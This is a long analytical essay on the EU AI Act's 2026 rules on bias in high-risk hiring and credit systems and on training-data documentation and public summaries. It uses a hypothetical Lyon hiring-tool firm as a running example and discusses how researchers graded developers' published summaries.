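| Hiring | Ranking CVs, scoring applicants' answers, searching social media for candidates | Helping a candidate improve a CV, scheduling interviews, flagging discriminatory wording in advertisements |
| Credit | Scoring people who apply for a consumer loan or mortgage | Explaining the application form, detecting fraud, scoring people only for travel loans or premium credit cards |
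| Education | Evaluating applications for admission, marking work that counts towards a final grade | Answering questions about admission requirements, giving feedback on pronunciation |

A hiring tool counts as high-risk if it "appreciably influences" the hiring process, even if it does not make the decision itself. For example, it might put some applicants at the top of a list.

The exclusion of travel loans is open to challenge. The entry in Annex III covers all systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The Commission limits it to essential services based on the heading above the entry and a recital. If that limit stands, a lender could use a biased system for travel loans without examining its data under Article 10. The equality directives would still prohibit the lender from refusing customers because of their sex or ethnic origin.

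People often ask language models to write job descriptions. If a recruiter decides the job's tasks and qualifications and the system only writes the description, the system is exempt from high-risk classification. If the system chooses the qualifications, it is high-risk, because those criteria influence who gets the job. The European Commission warns that a system drawing on past recruitment patterns could put disadvantaged groups at greater risk of discrimination.

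### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking an applicant's membership number against an official register.
- It improves the result of finished human work, for example by pointing out ambiguous wording in an exam that a teacher has written.
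- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by organising information from CVs in a searchable database.

The exemption does not cover a system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Lyon firm's tool does this when it ranks CVs, so the firm cannot use the exemption.

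A tool for finding discrimination can also be high-risk if it profiles people. The European Commission would exempt a system that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring, but not one that also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A company cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into small parts. For example, an AI agent might extract information from CVs, score the applicants and schedule interviews for the best ones. The extraction and scheduling might be exempt as separate products, but the draft guidelines treat the linked parts as one high-risk system.

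Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Before they sell the system, they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed removing the registration duty, but the final amendments kept it. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes this but objects that providers now have to give less information. The objection matters because the database is one of the few places where outsiders could notice that a provider had wrongly exempted itself.

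### When a general chatbot is high-risk

A general chatbot can rank CVs, mark essays and comment on a loan application, even if its provider did not build it for those tasks. According to the European Commission, such a chatbot is high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the same use.

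For instance, a company might forbid customers to use its chatbot to rank job applicants, but its website might show a manager uploading 50 CVs and asking for the best five. The chatbot would then be high-risk. It would not be if the website, instructions and sales materials were all consistent with the ban.

The Commission interprets "intended purpose" broadly. The Act distinguishes between the use a provider specifies and misuse it could foresee, but the Commission also takes foreseeability into account when deciding what the specified use covers. An offer to help with any office work does seem to include sorting job applications, though a provider could argue that it never specified hiring. If such general offers didn't count, a company could avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product vaguely.

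The classification also affects who has the provider's duties if the bank in Frankfurt uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. If the chatbot was already high-risk, its maker is the provider and the bank is a deployer. If the maker had effectively excluded hiring, the bank changes the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. Chatbot makers therefore have a reason to exclude every use on the high-risk list. A customer that ignored the exclusion would have to comply with Article 10 without having seen the chatbot's training data.

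### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. Developers use training data for "fitting" a system's "learnable parameters", the numbers that training adjusts. They use validation data to choose settings and notice when a system has merely memorised its examples, and testing data for an independent check before the system goes on sale.

Suppose the firm in Lyon fine-tunes a language model on 2,000 old hiring records from banks. The records cover 1,600 men and 400 women. Managers invited 480 of the men (30%) and 72 of the women (18%) to an interview.

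The firm must first consider where the records came from, why the banks originally collected them, and how it will clean and label them. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. If it treats an invitation as a sign of a good candidate, it assumes that the managers judged candidates well.

The data must then be relevant to ranking job applicants and "sufficiently representative", and the firm must make them as accurate and complete as it can. Their statistical properties must suit the groups on whom customers will use the tool. If about half of future applicants will be women, a data set that is 20% female is probably not representative enough. The firm must also consider the place and setting in which customers will use the tool. Records from American banks, for example, would contain few of the vocational qualifications common in Germany.

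Better representation does not necessarily remove bias. If the firm replaced some of the men's records with records from more women, it might have 1,000 of each, with 300 men and 180 women invited. The model would still learn the managers' preference for men.

The firm must therefore also examine the data for possible biases, without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain. Article 10(2)(f) covers biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Because the rule mentions fundamental rights separately from discrimination, it may also cover bias on grounds that the equality directives leave out, such as political opinion.

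The Act places particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If the firm retrained its tool each year on applicants whom banks had hired from the tool's shortlists, a small initial preference for men could grow.

Finally, the firm must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it has identified. One common method gives some records more weight than others in training. In the balanced data set, managers invited 480 of 2,000 people, or 24%. If the firm counts each invited woman as 1.33 people and each invited man as 0.8, and adjusts the weights of the rejected applicants to match, the weighted invitation rate is 24% for both sexes. This makes sense if the men and women were equally well qualified, which the firm would need to check. Article 10 does not prescribe a method or set a limit on the gap that may remain.

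### Whether Article 10 reaches pretraining data

The hiring records are clearly training data, but neither Article 10 nor the draft classification guidelines specify whether the firm must also examine the trillions of words on which the Californian company pretrained the model.

The definition of training data supports a broad reading, because pretraining fits the parameters of a model that is part of the hiring tool. The definition does not require the system provider to have done the training itself. Article 10 applies to systems that use techniques "involving the training of AI models with data", which describes a tool built on a language model, whoever trained the model. A broad reading also suits the purpose of the rule, because a model can learn from its pretraining text to associate men with leadership before the firm adds any hiring records.

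A narrower reading relies on the article's statement that the quality criteria apply to data sets "whenever such data sets are used", since the firm uses a finished model, not the text it was trained on. Data must also be relevant and representative for the system's intended purpose. The Californian company collected web text for a model with no particular purpose, so it is hard to see how anyone could decide whether that text was sufficiently complete for ranking bank clerks. The Act's separate chapter on model providers contains no general duty to examine data for discrimination, but a broad reading of Article 10 could impose one on them indirectly, through their customers.

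Under Article 10(6), if the development of a high-risk system does not use techniques involving the training of models, Article 10 applies only to the testing data. A firm that writes instructions for a bought model without fine-tuning it could argue that its own development involved no training. The wording allows this interpretation, but it also allows a narrower one, that the exception was written for systems where nobody trained a model at all, such as those that follow hand-written rules.

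Article 25 requires a written agreement under which the supplier gives the firm the help it needs to comply fully with the Act. Supporters of the broad reading can argue that this includes help complying with Article 10 for pretraining data. But Article 25 does not list data sets among the things to be supplied, and Recital 88 protects the supplier's trade secrets, so the Californian company could answer a request for the data with test results and a general description of its sources.

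Another argument is that the duty covers pretraining data only when one company provides both the model and the high-risk system. If the Californian company sold its own CV-ranking tool, it would have the provider's duties and hold all the data, so it could not claim to be unable to examine them. This reading makes the rule practical, but oddly, the duty would not cover the same pretraining text if the firm in Lyon sold a competing tool based on the same model. The Act's definitions do not support this difference either. The Act defines a downstream provider as one that integrates a model into a system, "regardless of whether the AI model is provided by themselves" or by another company.

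The narrower reading is probably better for a firm that buys a finished model, because Article 10's standards for data depend on a purpose that the pretraining text never had. The case for including pretraining data is stronger when the same company makes the model and the tool, though the same problem remains. The Commission may settle the question before the courts do. According to its classification draft, it is preparing guidelines on Article 25, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among those planned for 2026.

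### A small firm that never sees the pretraining data

If the firm in Lyon has 12 employees and buys access to the Californian model over the internet, the two readings have these results:

| Data | Who holds them | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Californian company | Not covered | Covered |
| Examples and ratings used in post-training | Californian company | Not covered | Covered |
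| Hiring records used for fine-tuning | Firm in Lyon | Covered | Covered |
| CVs used for testing | Firm in Lyon | Covered | Covered |

On the narrow reading, the firm has less to examine if it does not fine-tune the model, even though its tool may be just as biased. Article 9, on risk management, would still require the firm to test the tool before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. The firm must therefore decide how large a difference between groups it will tolerate, even though equality law sets no numerical limit.

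Testing for bias reliably takes more data than a small firm may expect. If a firm's tool shortlists 30% of men but only 25% of women, the firm needs about 1,250 CVs from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If women of Turkish origin made up 2% of applicants, the firm would have to collect about 62,500 CVs to get 1,250 from them.

Artificial CVs solve part of this problem. The firm can give the tool 1,000 CVs, each under both a German and a Turkish name, and compare the scores, as in the name-swapping studies described earlier. The test requires no access to the pretraining text and would detect a bias about names wherever the model had learned it. But it would miss a preference for certain schools, districts or unbroken careers that puts one group at a disadvantage. To find that, the firm would need to know more about real applicants.

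If the firm finds a bias, it cannot retrain the model from scratch. It could remove names, change the model's instructions, fine-tune the model on better examples or choose another supplier. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If no measure works well enough, it should not sell the tool for hiring. Under the broad reading, the firm would also need evidence about the training data from the Californian company, which has little reason to give a customer of this size more than it gives everyone else.

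### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A company that wants to check a tool for ethnic or religious bias usually lacks the data to do so. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The firm in Lyon can therefore compare results for men and women without a special exemption, but would need one to compare results for Muslims and Christians.

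The exemption in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The Californian company can now rely on Article 4a for a model, and the bank in Frankfurt can rely on it for the tool it uses.

The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For the newly included companies, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The text of Article 4a, which Osborne Clarke reproduce, adds six conditions for everyone:

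- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
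- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

The first condition would stop the firm in Lyon from collecting applicants' ethnic origin just to learn whether the tool reacts to Turkish names, because artificial CVs can show that. The firm would have a better case for collecting this data if it wanted to know whether the tool's preference for certain schools harms applicants of Turkish origin in practice. Guessing their origin from their names would not avoid the rule, because the Court of Justice has held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic are also protected.

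The bank has the real applications, but the engineers who could correct the tool work at the firm, and the ban on sharing apparently prevents the bank from sending them a file showing each applicant's religion. Now that Article 4a covers deployers, the bank could run the test itself and send the firm only the overall results.

Legislators disagreed about how wide the exemption should be. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission proposed in November 2025 that processing need only be "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing the processing only where it was strictly necessary and the possible harm from bias was sufficiently serious, according to a Mondaq summary. Parliament and the Council adopted the strict necessity standard. They did not add a general requirement that the harm be serious, but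 a company outside the high-risk rules must still link the bias to one of the listed harms.

Article 4a also states that it "does not create any obligation" to detect and correct bias. Orrick and Cuatrecasas report this as a general rule, but the sentence refers only to the paragraph on the newly included companies. The Californian company may use sensitive data to look for bias in its model but doesn't have to look, while the firm in Lyon must look for bias in its hiring tool once Article 10 applies to it.

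Companies can apparently use the exemption already, because it belongs to the Act's general provisions, which the delay to the high-risk rules does not affect. A careful company might still hesitate to use it, because any discrimination its tests revealed would then be documented.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 10 requires a system to be examined before sale, while Article 27 requires some deployers to consider how their own use of it will affect people. These deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, who will be affected, what harm those people may suffer and how staff will oversee it. They must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how to handle complaints.

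The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to anyone who uses a high-risk system for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public university would need an assessment for software that selects students. The bank in Frankfurt would need one for its credit-scoring system but not for its CV-ranking tool, because it is a private employer. This article therefore protects the bank's job applicants less than its borrowers, although the same bias in a language model could harm both.

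In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, developed by the AI Office with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the template follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a draft notice on who must use it and when. Deployers must complete the assessment before using a system, update it if relevant details change, and send the results to the authority that supervises the system. Comments on the draft are open until 15 January 2027.

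The assessment does not require the deployer to examine training data. A bank that knows only what the provider has told it may copy the provider's description of the risks into the form. The assessment will be more useful if the deployer has tested the system on its own customers.

### Missing standards and the delay to December 2027

The duties in Articles 10 and 27 do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, largely because technical standards were missing. Once the Official Journal has published the reference of a harmonised European standard, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

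The Commission requested these standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. By October 2026 the two bodies had published only one, on how providers should manage quality within their organisations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The others, including one on managing bias and another on the quality of data sets, were still in development. The firm in Lyon therefore has no agreed way to decide whether its 2,000 hiring records are "sufficiently representative".

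The new date applies whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules only after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, with a final deadline in case they were not. Parliament and the Council preferred a fixed date, according to Cuatrecasas. Companies therefore know when the duties begin, but they may have to comply without a standard on bias.

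The exemption for older tools is easy to obtain. A provider qualifies if it lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before 2 December 2027, and it can keep selling identical units until it significantly changes the design. This may help the makers of older hiring software more than the firm in Lyon. Developers of language models regularly withdraw old versions, and when the Californian company does so, the firm will have to put a new model into its tool. That would probably be a significant design change, and the firm would then have to comply with Article 10 in full.

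## What developers must document and publish about training data

When the firm in Lyon examines its hiring tool for bias, it depends on what the Californian company tells it about the text used to train the model. Article 53 of the AI Act sets the minimum that model providers must disclose. They must describe their training data in three separate documents, one for the AI Office, one for companies that build systems on the model, and one for the public. Only the document for the AI Office has to cover bias. Unlike the high-risk rules, these duties already apply to models released since August 2025.

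### Who receives which information

The technical documentation is the most detailed document, and Annex XI lists its minimum contents. The company must keep it up to date but hands it over only if the AI Office or a national authority requests it. It covers the kinds of data used to train, test and validate the model, where the data came from, the number of data points, and how the company obtained, selected and cleaned them. It must also describe measures to detect unsuitable sources and methods to detect "identifiable biases", where applicable.

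System providers get a shorter document under Annex XII, mostly about what the model can do and how to build it into a product. The only details it must include about the data are their type, provenance and curation methods, such as cleaning and filtering. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data, using a template from the Commission.

| Information about the data | AI Office, on request | System providers | Public |
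|---|---|---|---|
| Type and provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes, by category of source |
| Cleaning and filtering | Yes | Yes | Only measures on illegal content and copyright opt-outs |
| Amount | Yes | No | Within a broad range |
| Scope and main characteristics | Yes | No | General description |
| How the company obtained and selected the data | Yes | No | In part, mainly for web pages |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | Yes | No | Only for illegal content |
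| Methods to detect identifiable biases | Yes | No | No |

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to check that these documents, which the AI Office can compare, are consistent with one another.

Companies that signed the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice record the information in a Model Documentation Form, which marks who should receive each field. In the field on unsuitable sources, the company describes how it looked for material such as illegal content, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. In the field on bias, it describes the methods it used, "if any", to address identifiable biases in the data, so a company that used none can truthfully say so. Neither field goes to system providers. xAI did not sign this chapter, so it does not have to use the form, but it has the same duties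 under Article 53.

The firm in Lyon could still ask for more information. Annex XII sets a minimum, and Article 53 requires the Californian company to give system providers enough information to understand the model's limitations and meet their own obligations under the Act. Once Article 10 applies to the firm, those obligations will include examining data for bias. Under the Code, signatories should normally answer such requests within 14 days. But the company could cite trade secrets, as it could under Article 25.

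### The open-source exemption

Providers of some free and open-source models need not prepare the documents for the AI Office and system providers. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the company publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires large companies to obtain separate permission. A company that charges for access to the model also loses the exemption.

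The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section could use the exemption if the model were open. The 400-billion-parameter model is presumed to pose systemic risk, so its provider could not use the exemption even if that model were open.

Even exempt providers must publish the summary. Recital 104 of the Act gives a good reason for this: publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. A model's parameters contain no readable list of sources. The same reason would have supported keeping the requirement for the other two documents. As it is, providers of open models below the systemic-risk level do not have to document how they looked for bias in the data, even for the AI Office.

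In return, a firm that downloads such a model can run as many tests as it likes and retrain the model if it finds a problem. Article 25 still requires a written agreement, but it is hard to see how this would work for a model that thousands of firms have downloaded without contacting its developer.

### What the public summary contains

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all data used in training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not the data is protected by copyright. It excludes data used only when a finished model generates answers, such as web search results, unless the model is also trained on that data. The developer must publish the summary by the time it releases the model, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it continues training the model on new data, it must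 update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The first part of the template covers the data as a whole. For text, the company ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest amount in the middle range is 10,000 times the smallest. The lowest range would rarely apply to a complete language model, because by the formula in the first section, a model trained on a billion tokens would need about 17 trillion parameters to reach the Commission's compute indicator for general-purpose models. It makes more sense for a summary that covers only the data added to an existing model.

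The company must then describe its sources, in different detail for each kind.

**Public datasets.** The company must name and link to each "large" dataset that anyone can download for free. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the total size of the public datasets used for the same type of content, such as text, so at most 33 text datasets can qualify. If the Californian company used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. English Wikipedia has only several billion, so the company could include it in a general description of the smaller datasets without naming it.

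A company that has commercially licensed private datasets from rightsholders need only disclose this and state whether the data are text, images or something else. It must name any other private datasets whose use is publicly known, and describe the rest in general terms.

**Web pages.** The company must name the programs, called crawlers, that collected pages for it, and describe their behaviour and the types of website they visited. It must also list the 10% of domain names, such as "example.com", from which it took the most content. A small or medium-sized company must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

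MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that even this requirement was unclear to some readers. It most naturally means a tenth of the domains by number, but it could also mean the biggest domains that together supplied a tenth of the content, which would be a far shorter list.

The list also has a large gap, because it covers only pages that the company collected itself or paid someone to collect. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so developers who use it can link to it instead of listing domains. Readers can then look up the websites only if the company states which edition of the archive it used.

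**User data.** The company must disclose whether it trained the model on people's conversations with its AI products or on data from its other services, and describe those services. It need not report data that a customer supplied to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. The hiring records from the Lyon firm would therefore not appear in any public summary, even though they could bias the tool more than anything else in its training.

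**Synthetic data.** If training data was generated by another model that is on the market, the company must name that model and link to its summary. This also applies when one AI system rates another's answers during training. A model can pick up preferences this way, so the links could help someone trace a bias to an earlier model. The company gives a general description of any models it has kept in-house.

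**Other sources.** A final field covers material such as scanned books and examples that people wrote or rated. The company describes this material in its own words and does not have to report who the raters were or what instructions they received.

### The missing mix and the trade-secret argument

The template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. According to the explanatory notice, the Commission had to balance transparency against trade secrets, so it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. The Commission reasons that licensed data need little description because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them.

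This reasoning works better for copyright than for discrimination. A newspaper that sold its archive to the Californian company knows that its articles are in the data. But a woman who gets a lower score from the model because of her Turkish name has no contract with the newspaper or the company, and she has no way to find out what the model learned from the archive about people like her.

The share of training data that comes from each source matters a great deal for bias. Suppose two companies each train a model on 12 trillion tokens from the same three public datasets: a web archive, a collection of books and a collection of forum comments. One takes 5% of its tokens from the forums and the other takes 30%. The second model will probably learn more of the forums' insults and stereotypes. But both companies would tick the same box for size and name the same three datasets, so the required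 fields would not distinguish the two models.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, argues that complete summaries would reveal no meaningful trade secrets because all the major developers pretrain their models on more or less the same material, which is whatever they can get from the public web. If so, a list of domains is not much of a secret, but the mix looks more valuable, because companies can still compete on how they select and combine the same material. The Commission's decision to protect the mix is therefore easier to defend than the companies' reluctance to name their sources.

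Open Future had proposed a stricter template with precise figures for the size and composition of each dataset. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomes the Commission's wide view of who has an interest in the data, including people concerned about discrimination, but objects that the Commission used broad ranges instead of precise figures. As a compromise, the Commission could have required rough shares for each category, such as "10% to 25% forums and social media". This would not have revealed how a company chose individual documents.

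### Whether the summary can help against discrimination

The Commission's notice lists non-discrimination among the purposes of the summary. The Commission expects system providers to use the general characteristics of the data to assess how diverse the data are, and then to take measures against discrimination where appropriate.

Some fields could help a little. The company must describe the languages in the data, especially the official languages of the EU. It must also describe national, regional or demographic features, but only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to report. If the Californian company disclosed that nearly all its text was in English and from the United States, the firm in Lyon would have a reason to test whether the model understands French vocational qualifications.

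Diversity is a poor measure of bias, though. As with the hiring records, a model may learn from a great deal of text about women and still learn that they belong in junior jobs. The template has no field for how the text portrays a group, or for whether the company checked. Domain names reveal little about how a group is portrayed either, since a large discussion site can host both a knitting group and a racist one. A small forum devoted to racist abuse might not be listed at all.

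The summary could prompt a system provider to run a test it would not otherwise have thought of, but it cannot replace the test. It may be more useful to researchers. If several models show the same prejudice and their summaries list the same dataset, researchers can download and search that dataset, provided it is public.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that existing disclosures offer no way to compare how training data might affect different populations. He argues that even more detailed lists of training data would not be enough, because they would show what a company included but not why. For example, nobody outside the leading companies knows how their crawlers prioritise pages, and research suggests that such priorities can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites.

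Orr is right about the public documents. But Annex XI requires companies to record how they selected their data and their key design choices, including the reasons and assumptions behind those choices. Some of what he wants may therefore already exist in a file that the AI Office can request, but that the public and the firm in Lyon have no right to see.

### How researchers grade the summaries

The Commission did not publish a way to judge whether a summary is good enough, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed one in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the template into 242 metrics, each a single question, such as whether the company gave its name. The largest groups cover general information (54 metrics) and web pages (46).

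Each metric falls under one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a grade for transparency. Accessibility and comprehension count towards a grade for usefulness, meaning whether people could find, understand and act on the document. An assessor gives 1 point for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for a missing or evasive one, then multiplies the points by a weight for the metric's importance. The scores are averaged within each section, then across sections, and converted to a letter from A+ to F.

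The method has some limits. One person scored each document and another checked the result, so there were no two independent scores to compare. Blankvoort and his co-authors chose the weights themselves. They also treated optional fields as compulsory, to reward companies that volunteered more. A company can therefore lose marks for leaving out something the law does not require, so a C does not prove a breach. A high grade doesn't show that the data is good either, because a developer that had trained a model on racist text could earn an A+ by describing the text fully. Bria AI scored well for an image model that it reported training only on licensed material, which needs very little description.

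### From 5 summaries to 80

In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, the three researchers found only five documents to assess. Four were labelled as summaries. The fifth, a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. For GPT-5, OpenAI had published a single sentence listing public internet data, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.

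The best of the five came from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, for its open model Apertus. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams could fill in the template, companies with far more money could too. The comparison is fair on cost but less fair on legal risk, because a project that uses only openly available data has less reason to fear a copyright lawsuit.

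The large companies began to publish as the start of enforcement approached. Shortly after enforcement began on 2 August, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It had graded 38 of them, and the typical grade was C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none that the group could find.

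The group found summaries for about two-thirds of the entries on its list in August and a slightly smaller share in December, so these counts do not show that companies have become more diligent. The number of missing summaries may be too high. The group lists the summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as missing, although the related GPT-5.6 Luna has one. If both came from the same pretraining run, the Commission would treat them as one model, and a single summary might be enough. The group acknowledges this possibility but counts them separately because both are so advanced.

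These are some of the December grades:

| Model | Provider | Free to download | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | Yes | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Yes | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | Yes | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | Yes | B | C+ |
| Firefly (images) | Adobe | No | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | No | C+ | C |
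| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | Yes | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | No | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Yes | D | F |

Open models have both the best and the worst grades. The projects with the best grades all set out to be open about their data as well as their parameters. DeepSeek published its model's parameters but described the data poorly. Microsoft has improved, with a C+ for the transparency of several newer models.

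### What a reader learns about harmful or biased text

The summary for Bielik, a Polish language model from the volunteer project SpeakLeash, is one of the more informative. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, SpeakLeash used an optional field to say that the data include Polish and EU legal and administrative text, as well as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. A Silesian speaker can see from this that the developers considered her language, but not whether the Polish text in the data treats Silesians with contempt. Bielik is also a modified version of a Mistral model, and SpeakLeash only has to describe the data it added. The summary therefore doesn't cover the text from which the original model may have learned prejudices.

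Microsoft's document for Phi-4 is much less useful. Asked whether it had used public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document omits whole sections of the template, including the one on user data. A system provider worried about bias would learn almost nothing from it.

xAI's summary for Grok describes no measures to remove child sexual abuse material, even in the field on illegal content, as the AI Accountability Lab found in August. This does not prove that xAI took no such measures. After the Grok image case, though, the company had every reason to describe them if it had.

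Vague wording causes a similar problem. The group quotes Microsoft as saying it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did so for the model in question. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain month. Most companies named Common Crawl without the edition, and none had listed the websites it crawled. Google described a family of models in one document, so readers could not tell which data went into which model.

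The summaries can be hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

### The dispute between developers and the AI Office

In January 2026, five months after the duty began, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. This was a weak excuse, since both companies had signed the Code and the template had been available since July 2025. But some of the template's fields are unclear, as the confusion over the list of domains shows.

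The companies' better defence is the wording of the Act, which requires a "summary" that is comprehensive but not technically detailed. The template also lets companies write most answers in their own words, so a company can argue that a short, general answer is lawful even if researchers give it a D for usefulness. Companies can't use this defence to omit the list of domains, because the template expressly requires it from any company that crawls the web.

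Companies also have reasons to withhold information that have little to do with the template. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep their sources secret, since any source they name could become evidence against them. xAI has challenged a similar California law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Its constitutional arguments would not apply in the EU, where the template already allows for trade secrets.

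Open Future suspected in December 2025 that the companies were waiting for one another to publish first, because the AI Office could not yet penalise anyone. The timing of the summaries is consistent with this, but also with the more innocent explanation that companies prepared their documents for the date when enforcement would begin.

By early August, Euractiv was describing the labs as at odds with the EU over "half-hearted" disclosures. Later that month, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had formally requested information on copyright compliance from more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form on training data and those that had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

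The AI Office was still investigating the summaries in early December. A missing summary should be the easiest breach to prove, followed by a missing list of domains. Acting against a company that had filled in every field with general phrases would be harder. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office may check whether a company has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. The AI Office might miss a plausible but inaccurate description unless it also requested the technical documentation.

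## Whether harmful text must be removed from pretraining data

The public summary has a field for the steps a developer took to keep illegal content out of its training data. But the AI Act does not require every developer to take such steps, or to remove lawful text that is hateful, toxic or stereotyped. A company may pretrain a language model on abusive forums and crude jokes if it documents its data and complies with other laws.

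### What the template and the Code ask for

Section 3.2 of the template covers measures to avoid or remove illegal content, such as blocklists, keyword searches and classifiers (programs that sort documents into categories). The European Commission calls these measures "advisable" if the data are likely to include illegal content, especially child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. The Commission explains in its notice that a model might otherwise reproduce such content and spread it at scale.

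The European Commission says in its FAQ that the summary "includes details about the removal of illegal content", but the field requires only a general description. A sentence such as "we ran a blocklist and a classifier over our web data" would probably be enough. The company does not have to report how many documents it removed or how often the classifier was wrong.

The field does not cover lawful text, however offensive, or ordinary data selection, such as choosing text to make a model more capable. If the Californian company leaves out a forum because its posts are badly written, that decision does not belong in this field, even if it removes more abuse than a safety filter would.

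The Code of Practice goes a little further, but only for signatories of its safety chapter and only for models with systemic risk. The first of eight example safety mitigations that Samwald and colleagues list in Measure 5.1 is "filtering and cleaning training data". Their illustration concerns "unfaithful" reasoning traces, where the reasoning a model writes out does not match how it reached its answer, and not hate speech. A signatory that treats hateful content as a systemic risk could leave its training data unchanged and rely on refusal training and output filters. It would have to describe the measures it chose, and their limitations, in its Model Report.

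Other provisions, including the documentation duties and the 2026 amendments, do not require developers in general to clean their data either. Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems and probably does not cover the pretraining text of a model bought from another company.

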